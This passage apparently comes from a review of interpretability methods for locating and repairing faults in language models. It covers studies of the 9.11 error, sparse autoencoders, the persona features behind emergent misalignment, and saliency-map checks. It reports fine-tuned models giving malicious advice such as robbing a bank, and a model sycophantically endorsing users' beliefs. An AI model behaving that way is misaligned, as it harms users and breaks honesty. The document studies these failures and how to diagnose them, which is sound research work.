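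Yavuz shows that disabling a group of neurons can affect a model's answers more than disabling random neurons, even when the group doesn't carry the expected information. In a small model that answered two-option questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same activity for every question, and replacing it with their activity from another question changed almost nothing. The answers depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that the signal contained information about a particular city. The Bible neurons could likewise steadily push the model towards one kind of answer. Replacing their activity with their activity from other comparisons would help test this.

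The label for Transluce's neurons may also be too specific. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, has two automatic labels for one feature in layer 11 of this model: "lists and sequences" and Bible-style verse references. If Transluce's neurons respond to any numbering in which 11 follows 8, such as document sections, then switching them off could help for a reason unrelated to the Bible. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes the general point that a label taken from top-activating text may describe when a feature is active without describing what it causes.

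Meng and colleagues warn about overfitting, which is a risk when a tool offers many clusters to try. A commenter on Transluce's launch letter asked the model how many times the letter "r" occurs in "berry", and it answered zero. The commenter suppressed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and the model correctly answered two. A single success could easily be luck. The 1,280 comparisons are much better evidence, though they would be stronger if Transluce had chosen the neurons before seeing any results.

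### One question in three formats

Sandoval (2025) reports in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that the error depends on the prompt's format. The model always answered correctly when the word "Answer" followed the question. It always failed when "Q" came before the question and "A" after it, and failed 95% of the time in the chat format Meta trained it to use.

Sandoval first looked for the layer at which the successful and failing runs diverge, by converting the stream after each layer into next-token probabilities. At layer 25, the successful run gave the token "9" a probability of 22.2% according to the text, or 58.5% according to a figure. The failing run gave it 0.3% and favoured "both". Sandoval treats "9" as the start of the right answer, but the wrong answer, "9.11", also starts with "9", so this difference doesn't show that the model had chosen the right number.

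The next step was activation patching, which here meant copying activations from the successful run into the failing one. Copying a whole layer's output produced nonsense, such as strings of slashes and "php". Copying only the attention output of layer 10 produced the right answer in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, while doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying from the failing run into the successful one caused the error every time.

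Sandoval concludes from the nonsense that the two formats use incompatible representations, but a simpler possible explanation is that the patch misaligned the prompts. The prompts have different lengths, and the patch covered only the positions that both have. The "Q" at the start of one prompt shifts all the later words, so the activity for one word would land on another. If the prompts had the same length and the patch replaced the entire stream at every position, the later layers would receive exactly what they received in the successful run and would give its answer. The successful patch at layer 10 has the same alignment problem, which makes it hard to say what information it supplied. The paper also describes that patch as two different interventions, copying what the heads output and copying how much weight they give each token.

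The 1,000 trials of one question are also close to a single observation, because Sandoval had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. This makes a failure rate of 95% hard to explain. A table of results for other models lists error rates such as 95% and 85%, which cannot come from the ten runs per model that Sandoval describes.

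More number pairs would be more informative than more repetitions. Sandoval tried five.

| Pair | With "Answer" | With "Q" and "A" | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

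Only two pairs showed the error, and the repair worked on one of them. But the paper describes the repair as succeeding whenever the error occurs, in 80% of the pairs.

### Even and odd heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval's most surprising claim is that the even-numbered heads compare numbers and the odd-numbered ones do not. According to Sandoval, patching any eight of the 16 even heads repairs the error completely, patching seven or fewer does nothing, and patching odd heads never helps.

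A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their numbering is essentially arbitrary. If 16 of the 32 heads did specialise in numbers, they could be any of about 601 million sets, only one of which consists of all the even-numbered heads. A mistake in the code that selects the heads, for instance, would be a much more likely explanation for the even-numbered pattern than a rule the model learned in training.

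The paper also contradicts itself about the heads. Its introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success, but its abstract says eight are enough. One figure shows every even-numbered head repairing the error on its own, while a table lists a success rate of zero for single heads.

The reported procedure is hard to believe as well. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which comes to 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. Elsewhere, Sandoval reports more than 3,000 trials in total and four to five hours of computing time, with the model processing one prompt at a time. Finishing 6.6 million runs in five hours would require more than 360 answers per second.

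Sandoval explains the threshold of eight heads with five SAE features that must all be active. In this account, each even head contributes to two or three of the features, so eight heads guarantee all five and seven guarantee only four. But picking one contributing head for each feature would activate all five features with at most five heads. Some groups of five should therefore succeed, yet Sandoval reports that every group of seven or fewer fails. The features are also uncertain, because Neuronpedia lists the SAEs Sandoval used, Llama Scope, under the base version of the model, before Meta trained it to follow instructions.

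The attention measurements don't fit a split between even and odd heads either. Sandoval says that 59% of the heads in layer 10, or about 19, show the pattern that fixes the error, which is strong attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. At least three of those heads must be odd-numbered. The head whose attention differs most between formats, number 27, is also odd-numbered. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such attention as a possible sign that a head is doing nothing.

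Nobody seems to have published a replication. One would be fairly easy to run, since the model is public and the basic claim concerns a single layer. But the appendix lists the "Q" and "A" wording as the successful prompt, while the main text reports that this wording fails every time. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to work out which prompt was which.

### Other explanations of the error

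*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way the model splits numbers into tokens. The number 9.11 typically becomes "9", "." and "11", and a model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.8 or 9.9 because 11 is greater than 8 or 9. On this account, the fault is in the input encoding, before any neuron or attention head is involved.

That account also predicts errors on 8.7 versus 8.12 and 3.4 versus 3.25, but the model got both right in Sandoval's test. The September 11 explanation fits those two results, since 8.12 and 3.25 are not famous dates, but it doesn't explain the error on 10.9 versus 10.11. Five pairs are too few to decide between the explanations, and several causes may contribute.

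A model may contain the right answer even when it gives the wrong one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave the same Llama model pairs of numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The model correctly said which was larger 55% of the time, while a linear classifier trained on the model's activity picked the larger number 95% of the time. Additional training on such questions raised the model's own accuracy to 96%, without anyone locating a faulty part.

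These are different questions, and Yuchi and colleagues found that models made no errors when comparing numbers in the same notation. They also didn't test how the model uses the information their classifier detects. But if something similar happens with 9.8 and 9.11, an engineer should look for the fault in how later parts of the model use the comparison, rather than in the part that makes it.

For a mechanism that could be checked step by step, the best example comes from another model. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two whole numbers:

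1. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second.
2. Adding this to the stream puts both sizes in the same place, along two nearly perpendicular directions.
3. Six neurons in the layer's MLP respond to particular ranges of numbers or compare the two within those ranges.
4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these results to indicate which number is larger.

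The researchers could change the model's answer by moving its activity along the two directions. The effect was much weaker when they held the 12 neurons fixed. They also found that the model computes the position of the larger number, not its value. When they copied activity from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the larger number came first in the original run.

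If Llama made an error while using a mechanism like this, an engineer could check whether the first number had arrived, then whether the neurons for that range had compared the two numbers correctly. These checks would be much more like checking `insert` than anything in the two accounts of the 9.11 error.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies a group of 28 neurons for addition in layer 18 of the base Llama model. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), setting these neurons to zero lowers accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowers it only from 95% to 86%. The 28 neurons also help with calculations about cyclic concepts such as hours, so changing them to fix one kind of sum could affect other tasks.

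### What two repairs show about one fault

Transluce's repair acts on MLP neurons and Sandoval's on attention heads, but both could affect the same causal chain. The heads in layer 10 might bring in information that activates verse and date neurons in later layers. To test this, a researcher could apply Sandoval's patch and then reset those neurons to their activations from the failing run. If the error came back, the patch would be working through those neurons.

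Sandoval didn't report that test, but did use Monitor's code to find neurons that are active on "9.11". The most active neuron's activity was 1.68 in the successful format and 1.80 in the chat format, and the others also differed little in absolute terms. Sandoval doesn't say whether any of them were Bible neurons, but if they were, they would be active whether or not the model answered correctly. Sandoval also tried to correct eight neurons by adding the difference between their activity in the two formats, but this never fixed the error.

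The two repairs may instead have little in common. The question has only two plausible answers, so anything that pushes the model towards 9.8 will look like a repair. Yuchi and colleagues found that two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, nearly always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were. Sandoval's prompts always put 9.8 first, so a patch that made the model pick the first number would fix the error without improving its arithmetic. Putting 9.8 second would reveal this.

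Neither investigation therefore establishes where the fault is, even though the model as a whole has a perfect specification. The closest thing its parts have to a specification is a neuron's description. This can be tested separately by checking how well it predicts the neuron's activity on new text, but it covers only what activates the neuron, not what the neuron should add to the stream. The only description of Sandoval's heads comes from the experiment that is supposed to show what they do.

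There is better evidence that these parts cause the failure. Switching off the Bible neurons prevented almost half of the errors in a large test, so these neurons, or a signal they carry, probably contribute to many of the errors. Sandoval's patch had a complete effect in both directions, but the result comes from a single pair of numbers.

Little is known about whether the repairs affect other behaviour. The 1,280 comparisons don't show whether a model without its Bible neurons can still find a verse. Sandoval marked the repair as not applicable to the three pairs that the model already answered correctly, but these are the tests a programmer would rerun after changing the code. According to *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from NYU Tandon, Sandoval's engineering school, the repair improves accuracy by 60% without affecting overall performance.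 Sandoval's paper doesn't test overall performance, and its 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced before the answer changed.

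## Failures traced to learned features in large language models

The Bible neurons illustrate a difficulty with tracing failures to neurons. One neuron can help represent several unrelated features (superposition), so a short label for it may be only roughly right. Many researchers therefore look for the features themselves, as directions in a layer's activity. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the second network whose features Arora and colleagues compared with neurons.

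### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE converts a layer's activity *h* into a much longer list of feature activities *z*, then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are adjustable constants. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so the copy *ĥ* is essentially a sum of directions, each multiplied by that feature's activity. In the standard version, which Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

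loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (sum of the activities in *z*).

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why the penalty helps. When only the second feature is present, the neurons' activity is (−1/2, √3/2). An SAE whose directions match the three features can reproduce this perfectly with one feature at an activity of 1, for a loss of λ. An SAE that used the neurons' own axes would need two features to do the same, with activities of 0.5 and 0.87, for a loss of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the directions that the network uses, at least in this simple case. The penalty also makes the SAE understate the feature slightly, because the loss is lowest at an activity of 1 − λ/2. Newer designs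 such as TopK avoid this by keeping the *k* largest activities and setting the rest to zero.

The result is a numbered list of unnamed directions. Researchers label each feature from the passages on which it is most active, much as Transluce labelled neurons. They may also check which output tokens the feature's direction promotes most. As with neurons, a mismatch may mean that the feature or its label is wrong.

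A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also have gaps that an engineer might mistake for faults in the language model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction.

### A feature for villains

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers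 measured this "emergent misalignment" with 44 test prompts, counting answers that showed an intention to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

To find the cause, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. They recorded each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts in both models and picked the 1,000 features that had risen most.
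2. They steered the original model with each of these features, adding its direction to the activity at every token, and looked for malicious answers.
3. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether the malicious answers went away.

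The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature made the original model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

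Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a satire feature could cause factual errors. These differences are better evidence that the features have distinct roles than a single misalignment score would be, although no feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

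Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, because they are more likely to give such advice. If so, the toxic persona feature still does what its label describes, and a model presumably needs something like it to write a convincing villain in a novel. But the feature is now also active when the model answers as an assistant. The fault would lie in whatever activates the feature, as when a program calls a correct function at the wrong time.

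### Three ways to repair the same model

Features that had become less active also affected misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. The feature with the largest drop is normally very active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

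Many of the features that could repair the failure in this way did little to cause it when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI therefore calls these features "protective" and the villain features "drivers". An engineer can make the model behave by either suppressing a driver or restoring a protective feature, so a successful repair does not show where the fault was. Hase and colleagues found much the same for edits to different layers.

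The third repair requires no knowledge of features. Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though the paper gives 120), misalignment fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had not fully undone what the model had learned about code.

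Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the behaviour, could provoke it reliably, and had a copy of the model from just before it appeared.

### Scoring features in a single model

Another weakness of comparing two models is that the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the failure. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs only the failing model.

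Let *a* be the layer's activity at one token of the prompt, *ā* its average over many prompts, and *d* a feature's direction. Let *L* be the loss on a particular completion, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, and *g* the gradient of *L* with respect to *a*. If the researchers replaced the activity along *d* with its average, the loss would rise by approximately

δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

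Suppose the activity along *d* is 3, its average is 1, and the gradient along *d* is −0.2. Then δ is 0.4, so the completion would be about a third less likely if the activity were at its average. Like the attribution formula given earlier, this one needs only one backward pass for all the features, of which there are roughly two million here. It is also inaccurate when the gradient changes between the actual and average activity.

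The formula also skips the SAE's first step and uses the raw activity along *d*. In the example with three features, the activity along the first direction is −1/2 when only the second feature is present. A feature can therefore get a sizeable score on a prompt where the SAE would count it as inactive.

To focus on the failure, the researchers ran the same prompt repeatedly until they had one bad completion and one good one. The model reads the prompt before it writes either, so the activity on the prompt is the same for both and only the gradients, *g* and *g′*, differ:

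difference in score = −((*g* − *g′*) · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

A feature scores highly if it was unusually active on the prompt and made the bad completion more likely relative to the good one. The researchers averaged this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs.

They tested the method on two failing models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. For each failure, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring features, adding each to a separate, well-behaved model and subtracting it from the failing one. GPT-5 graded the answers. These features changed the behaviour more often, and by more on average, than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two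 models.

Steering is a useful check because it does not rely on the approximation that selected the features. However, Dupré la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause a completion from those that did cause it, which must also have been active at the time. Adding a feature to a well-behaved model tests whether it could cause the completion, while subtracting it from the failing model comes closer to testing whether it did.

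### One feature behind two failures

The same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. (These are presumably percentage points, since the first model showed no misalignment to begin with.) The feature makes output tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "utterly" more likely. It is most active on long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory text.

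This does not rule out a single function. A fault in `insert` would cause failures in every program that sorts a list with it, but `insert` would still have only one function. If the feature makes text more extreme, it might turn bad advice into malice in one model and polite agreement into gushing approval in another. Just as it would be a mistake to call a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor, it would be a mistake to call this the misalignment feature because of the first experiment.

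The evidence for "makes text more extreme" is also incomplete. The feature activates on political argument, but adding it at high strength produces inflammatory language, which is not obviously the same thing. To support the claim that the feature has a single function, researchers would have to predict from the label what it does in other settings, such as film reviews or football commentary. This matters for repair because suppressing the feature to stop a model from flattering its users might also make it worse at writing an angry speech.

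### How familiar names switch off a refusal

Anthropic's study of invented answers comes closest to finding a part that fails to do its job. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. Each of its 30 million features can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and later ones.

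The researchers build a replacement model that uses these features in place of the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they keep the attention patterns from the original model's run and add error terms to correct for whatever the features miss. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They diagram these contributions in an attribution graph, removing the weak ones and grouping similar features by hand.

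A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, a replacement model without error terms or other corrections predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model, and finalize the labels and groups before seeing the results.

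When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku outputs an apology and a statement that it cannot find a record of him. The graph suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

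The mechanism can fail. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not name one. Several of the familiar-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, but the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and suppressed its refusal without having a correct answer.

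Three interventions support this account:

- Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport.
- Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical".
- Inhibiting the familiar-name and known-answer features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt made it refuse.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt unexpectedly did not produce a refusal. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

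Whether these features failed depends on their function. If their function is to recognise familiar names, they worked correctly for Karpathy, and the fault is that the model treats familiarity as knowledge. If their function is to signal that the model knows the answer, they failed. An engineer could check this second description against something other than the features' own behaviour, which was not possible with the vehicle neuron. The engineer could ask the model about many researchers in a format that discourages refusals, mark the answers, and see whether the features are active only for the names where the model is right. Signalling that the model knows the answer would also be close to an intended function, because Anthropic trains the model not to guess when it lacks an answer.

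The fault is harder to repair than to locate. Inhibiting the features stops the model from inventing a paper, but the Jordan experiment shows that inhibiting such features can also make the model unsure of things it knows. A proper fix would have to make the features respond differently to Karpathy and Jordan, and these experiments do not show how to do that.

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs also do not explain why a head attends to one word and not another, because attention patterns are fixed in advance.

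### Features that depend on the random seed

A diagnosis that names an SAE feature would be less convincing if a second SAE, trained in the same way, lacked that feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features had clear, accurate labels, so a good label does not show that another SAE would contain the same feature.

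The overlap between runs depends heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs than in larger ones, and more in SAEs with the standard penalty than in TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the other runs or, less often, in hardly any.

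Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's copy and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to details such as punctuation or parts of words. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activity, though each SAE divided it differently. Similarly, the bank's two networks computed the same score with different neurons.

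The size of the SAE also affects the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An engineer who found a fault in the Einstein feature would still have to check whether it lay in one of these narrower features.

If adding a direction makes a model malicious, it does so whether or not another SAE would have found that direction, so instability across SAEs does not directly undermine the steering results. But it weakens the further claim that the direction is a natural part of the model with a function of its own.

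### How much of an SAE's success is real

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find true features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activity made from 3,200 known features. Some of these features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Since many failures involve rare situations, the missing features may be the ones an engineer needs.

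The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on real language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
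| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE with mostly random directions can thus have features that are easy to label and useful for edits. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The persona and familiar-name studies have more specific evidence, but a comparison with partly random SAEs would strengthen it.

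### Comparisons with simpler tools

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activity of a Gemma 2 model. They tested the classifiers on new kinds of request, including some with new tricks for getting round the model's safety training. An ordinary linear classifier, which uses all of a layer's activity, was nearly perfect. A classifier based on one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A classifier based on about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse on the new requests. A linear classifier trained on the SAE's copy of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

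The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because other groups had similar results. It still found SAEs useful for debugging data. For example, it had used features to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Simpler methods may be enough for this too, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that such methods matched SAEs at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

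Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test whether SAEs break activity down correctly, because even a perfect set of features might not give a classifier that works better on new cases. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

Marks sees more promise in removing a known bad influence when no data separate it from other influences. He and his colleagues had worked on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. They removed the features that a person would judge irrelevant to the task, without using examples labelled by gender. This is close to localised debugging, since a person decides what the classifier should ignore and the repair acts on those parts. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies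 also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models and turned to methods it could test on practical tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

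### When a better estimate does not lead to a better repair

An engineer who understands a part still has to choose what to do to it. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested whether more accurate estimates lead to better choices. One task used 13 of the attention heads that help GPT-2 small choose between "Mary" and "John". Erramilli fitted several statistical models to measurements of 160 combinations of removed heads, then used them to predict the effects of removing other combinations. For each model, the combination selected was the one predicted to lower the right name's advantage by a target amount.

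Accounting for interactions between groups of heads reduced the average prediction error from 0.486 to 0.395, but the choices hardly improved, missing the target by 1.015 on average instead of 1.016. The statistical models predicted each combination's average effect, and combinations with the same average effect can miss the target by different amounts. If the target is 1, a combination that lowers the advantage by 1 on every prompt always meets it, while one that lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest has the same average but misses by 1 every time.

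In a later test with a target of 1, Erramilli trained a statistical model to predict the average miss. Its choices of heads to remove were 18.5% better than those of a model trained to predict the average effect, and 10.9% better than removing no heads from GPT-2. But with a target of 0.5, its choices were 46% worse than removing none. Engineers comparing possible repairs should therefore also consider making no repair.

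This also matters for the persona features, because the researchers ranked them largely by their average effect on misalignment. A feature that greatly improves most answers but makes a few much worse could rank above one that helps a little every time. For a model that gives medical advice, the second might be the better repair.

Erramilli also compared SAE features with a layer's full activity for finding programs with hidden backdoors. About 1% of the programs had a backdoor, and a reviewer could inspect only 2% of all the programs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier based on SAE features missed 4.7 backdoors on average, while one that used the full activity of the same layer missed 2.1. In the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 12.7 and 6.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the one for Qwen2.5-7B had fewer active features than its makers reported, and the one for Qwen3.5-9B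 came from a version of the model without the final stages of training.

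## Whether post hoc explanations reveal known defects

When a model fails in ordinary use, the true cause is usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation of the failure against it. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a defect themselves. For example, they might paste a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of one class in the training set, train a network, and check whether explanations of its answers identify the tag as important. Most of these tests concern post hoc explanations that identify the important parts of the input, not of the network. An engineer can't use such explanations to locate a faulty neuron, but could use them to work out what kind of fault to look for.

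### Saliency maps and Shapley values

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of a picture mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the answer's score *S* with respect to each pixel's value *x*ᵢ:

saliency of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Several other methods use gradients. Gradient × input is the earlier attribution formula applied to pixels. Integrated gradients replaces the gradient in that formula with its average over a series of pictures between a blank one and the real one, much as EAP-IG does for connections. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM measures importance in the last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarser.

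Shapley values, which SHARPEN uses to score neurons, can also score inputs:

Shapley value of feature *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier features and *i*) − *v*(earlier features)].

Here *v* is the model's average output when only the listed features have their actual values. Suppose a bank scores applicants by 3 × income − 2 × debt, and the average applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, for a score of 5. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 scores 10. Income gets a Shapley value of 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 and debt gets −2 × (1 − 2) = 2, which add up to the difference of 5 between this applicant's score and the average applicant's. For models with many features, software such as SHAP estimates the values.

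### Maps that stay the same when the network changes

A saliency map that explains a network's answer should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. An engineer relying on guided backpropagation would therefore see much the same outline of a bird whether the network could recognise birds or had learned nothing.

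Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the ranking of pixels by score, from most negative to most positive, stopped resembling the original almost at once. The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the picture's pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels have the value zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible.

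In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, yet the maps produced by guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a digit. The researchers compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which picks out outlines without using a trained network.

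Failing these tests is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The similarity scores can also mislead. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that the scores can stay high because some of the input's structure survives when researchers randomise the layers from the top down.

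*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing both tests is not enough. A program that turned a network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass them.

### Defects in the data, the weights and the test pictures

A map that depends on the weights may still not help anyone find a defect. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of defect in image classification and compared the maps from several methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, the model's predictions and maps from one of three gradient methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

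| Defect | What the maps showed | Median ratings with the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 4, 4, 3 |
| False cue in the background | Most methods highlighted the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Similar maps whether a picture's label was right or wrong | 1, 2, 1 |
| Random weights | Guided backpropagation and related methods hardly changed | Participants rejected the model |
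| Test pictures of an unfamiliar kind | Sometimes similar maps from suitable and unsuitable models | Participants did not recommend the model |

To plant the false cue, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. The researchers compared the maps from 15 explanation methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods had similarity scores between 0.44 and 0.70, where 1 means identical, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, but that standard incorporates each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compares the method with itself.

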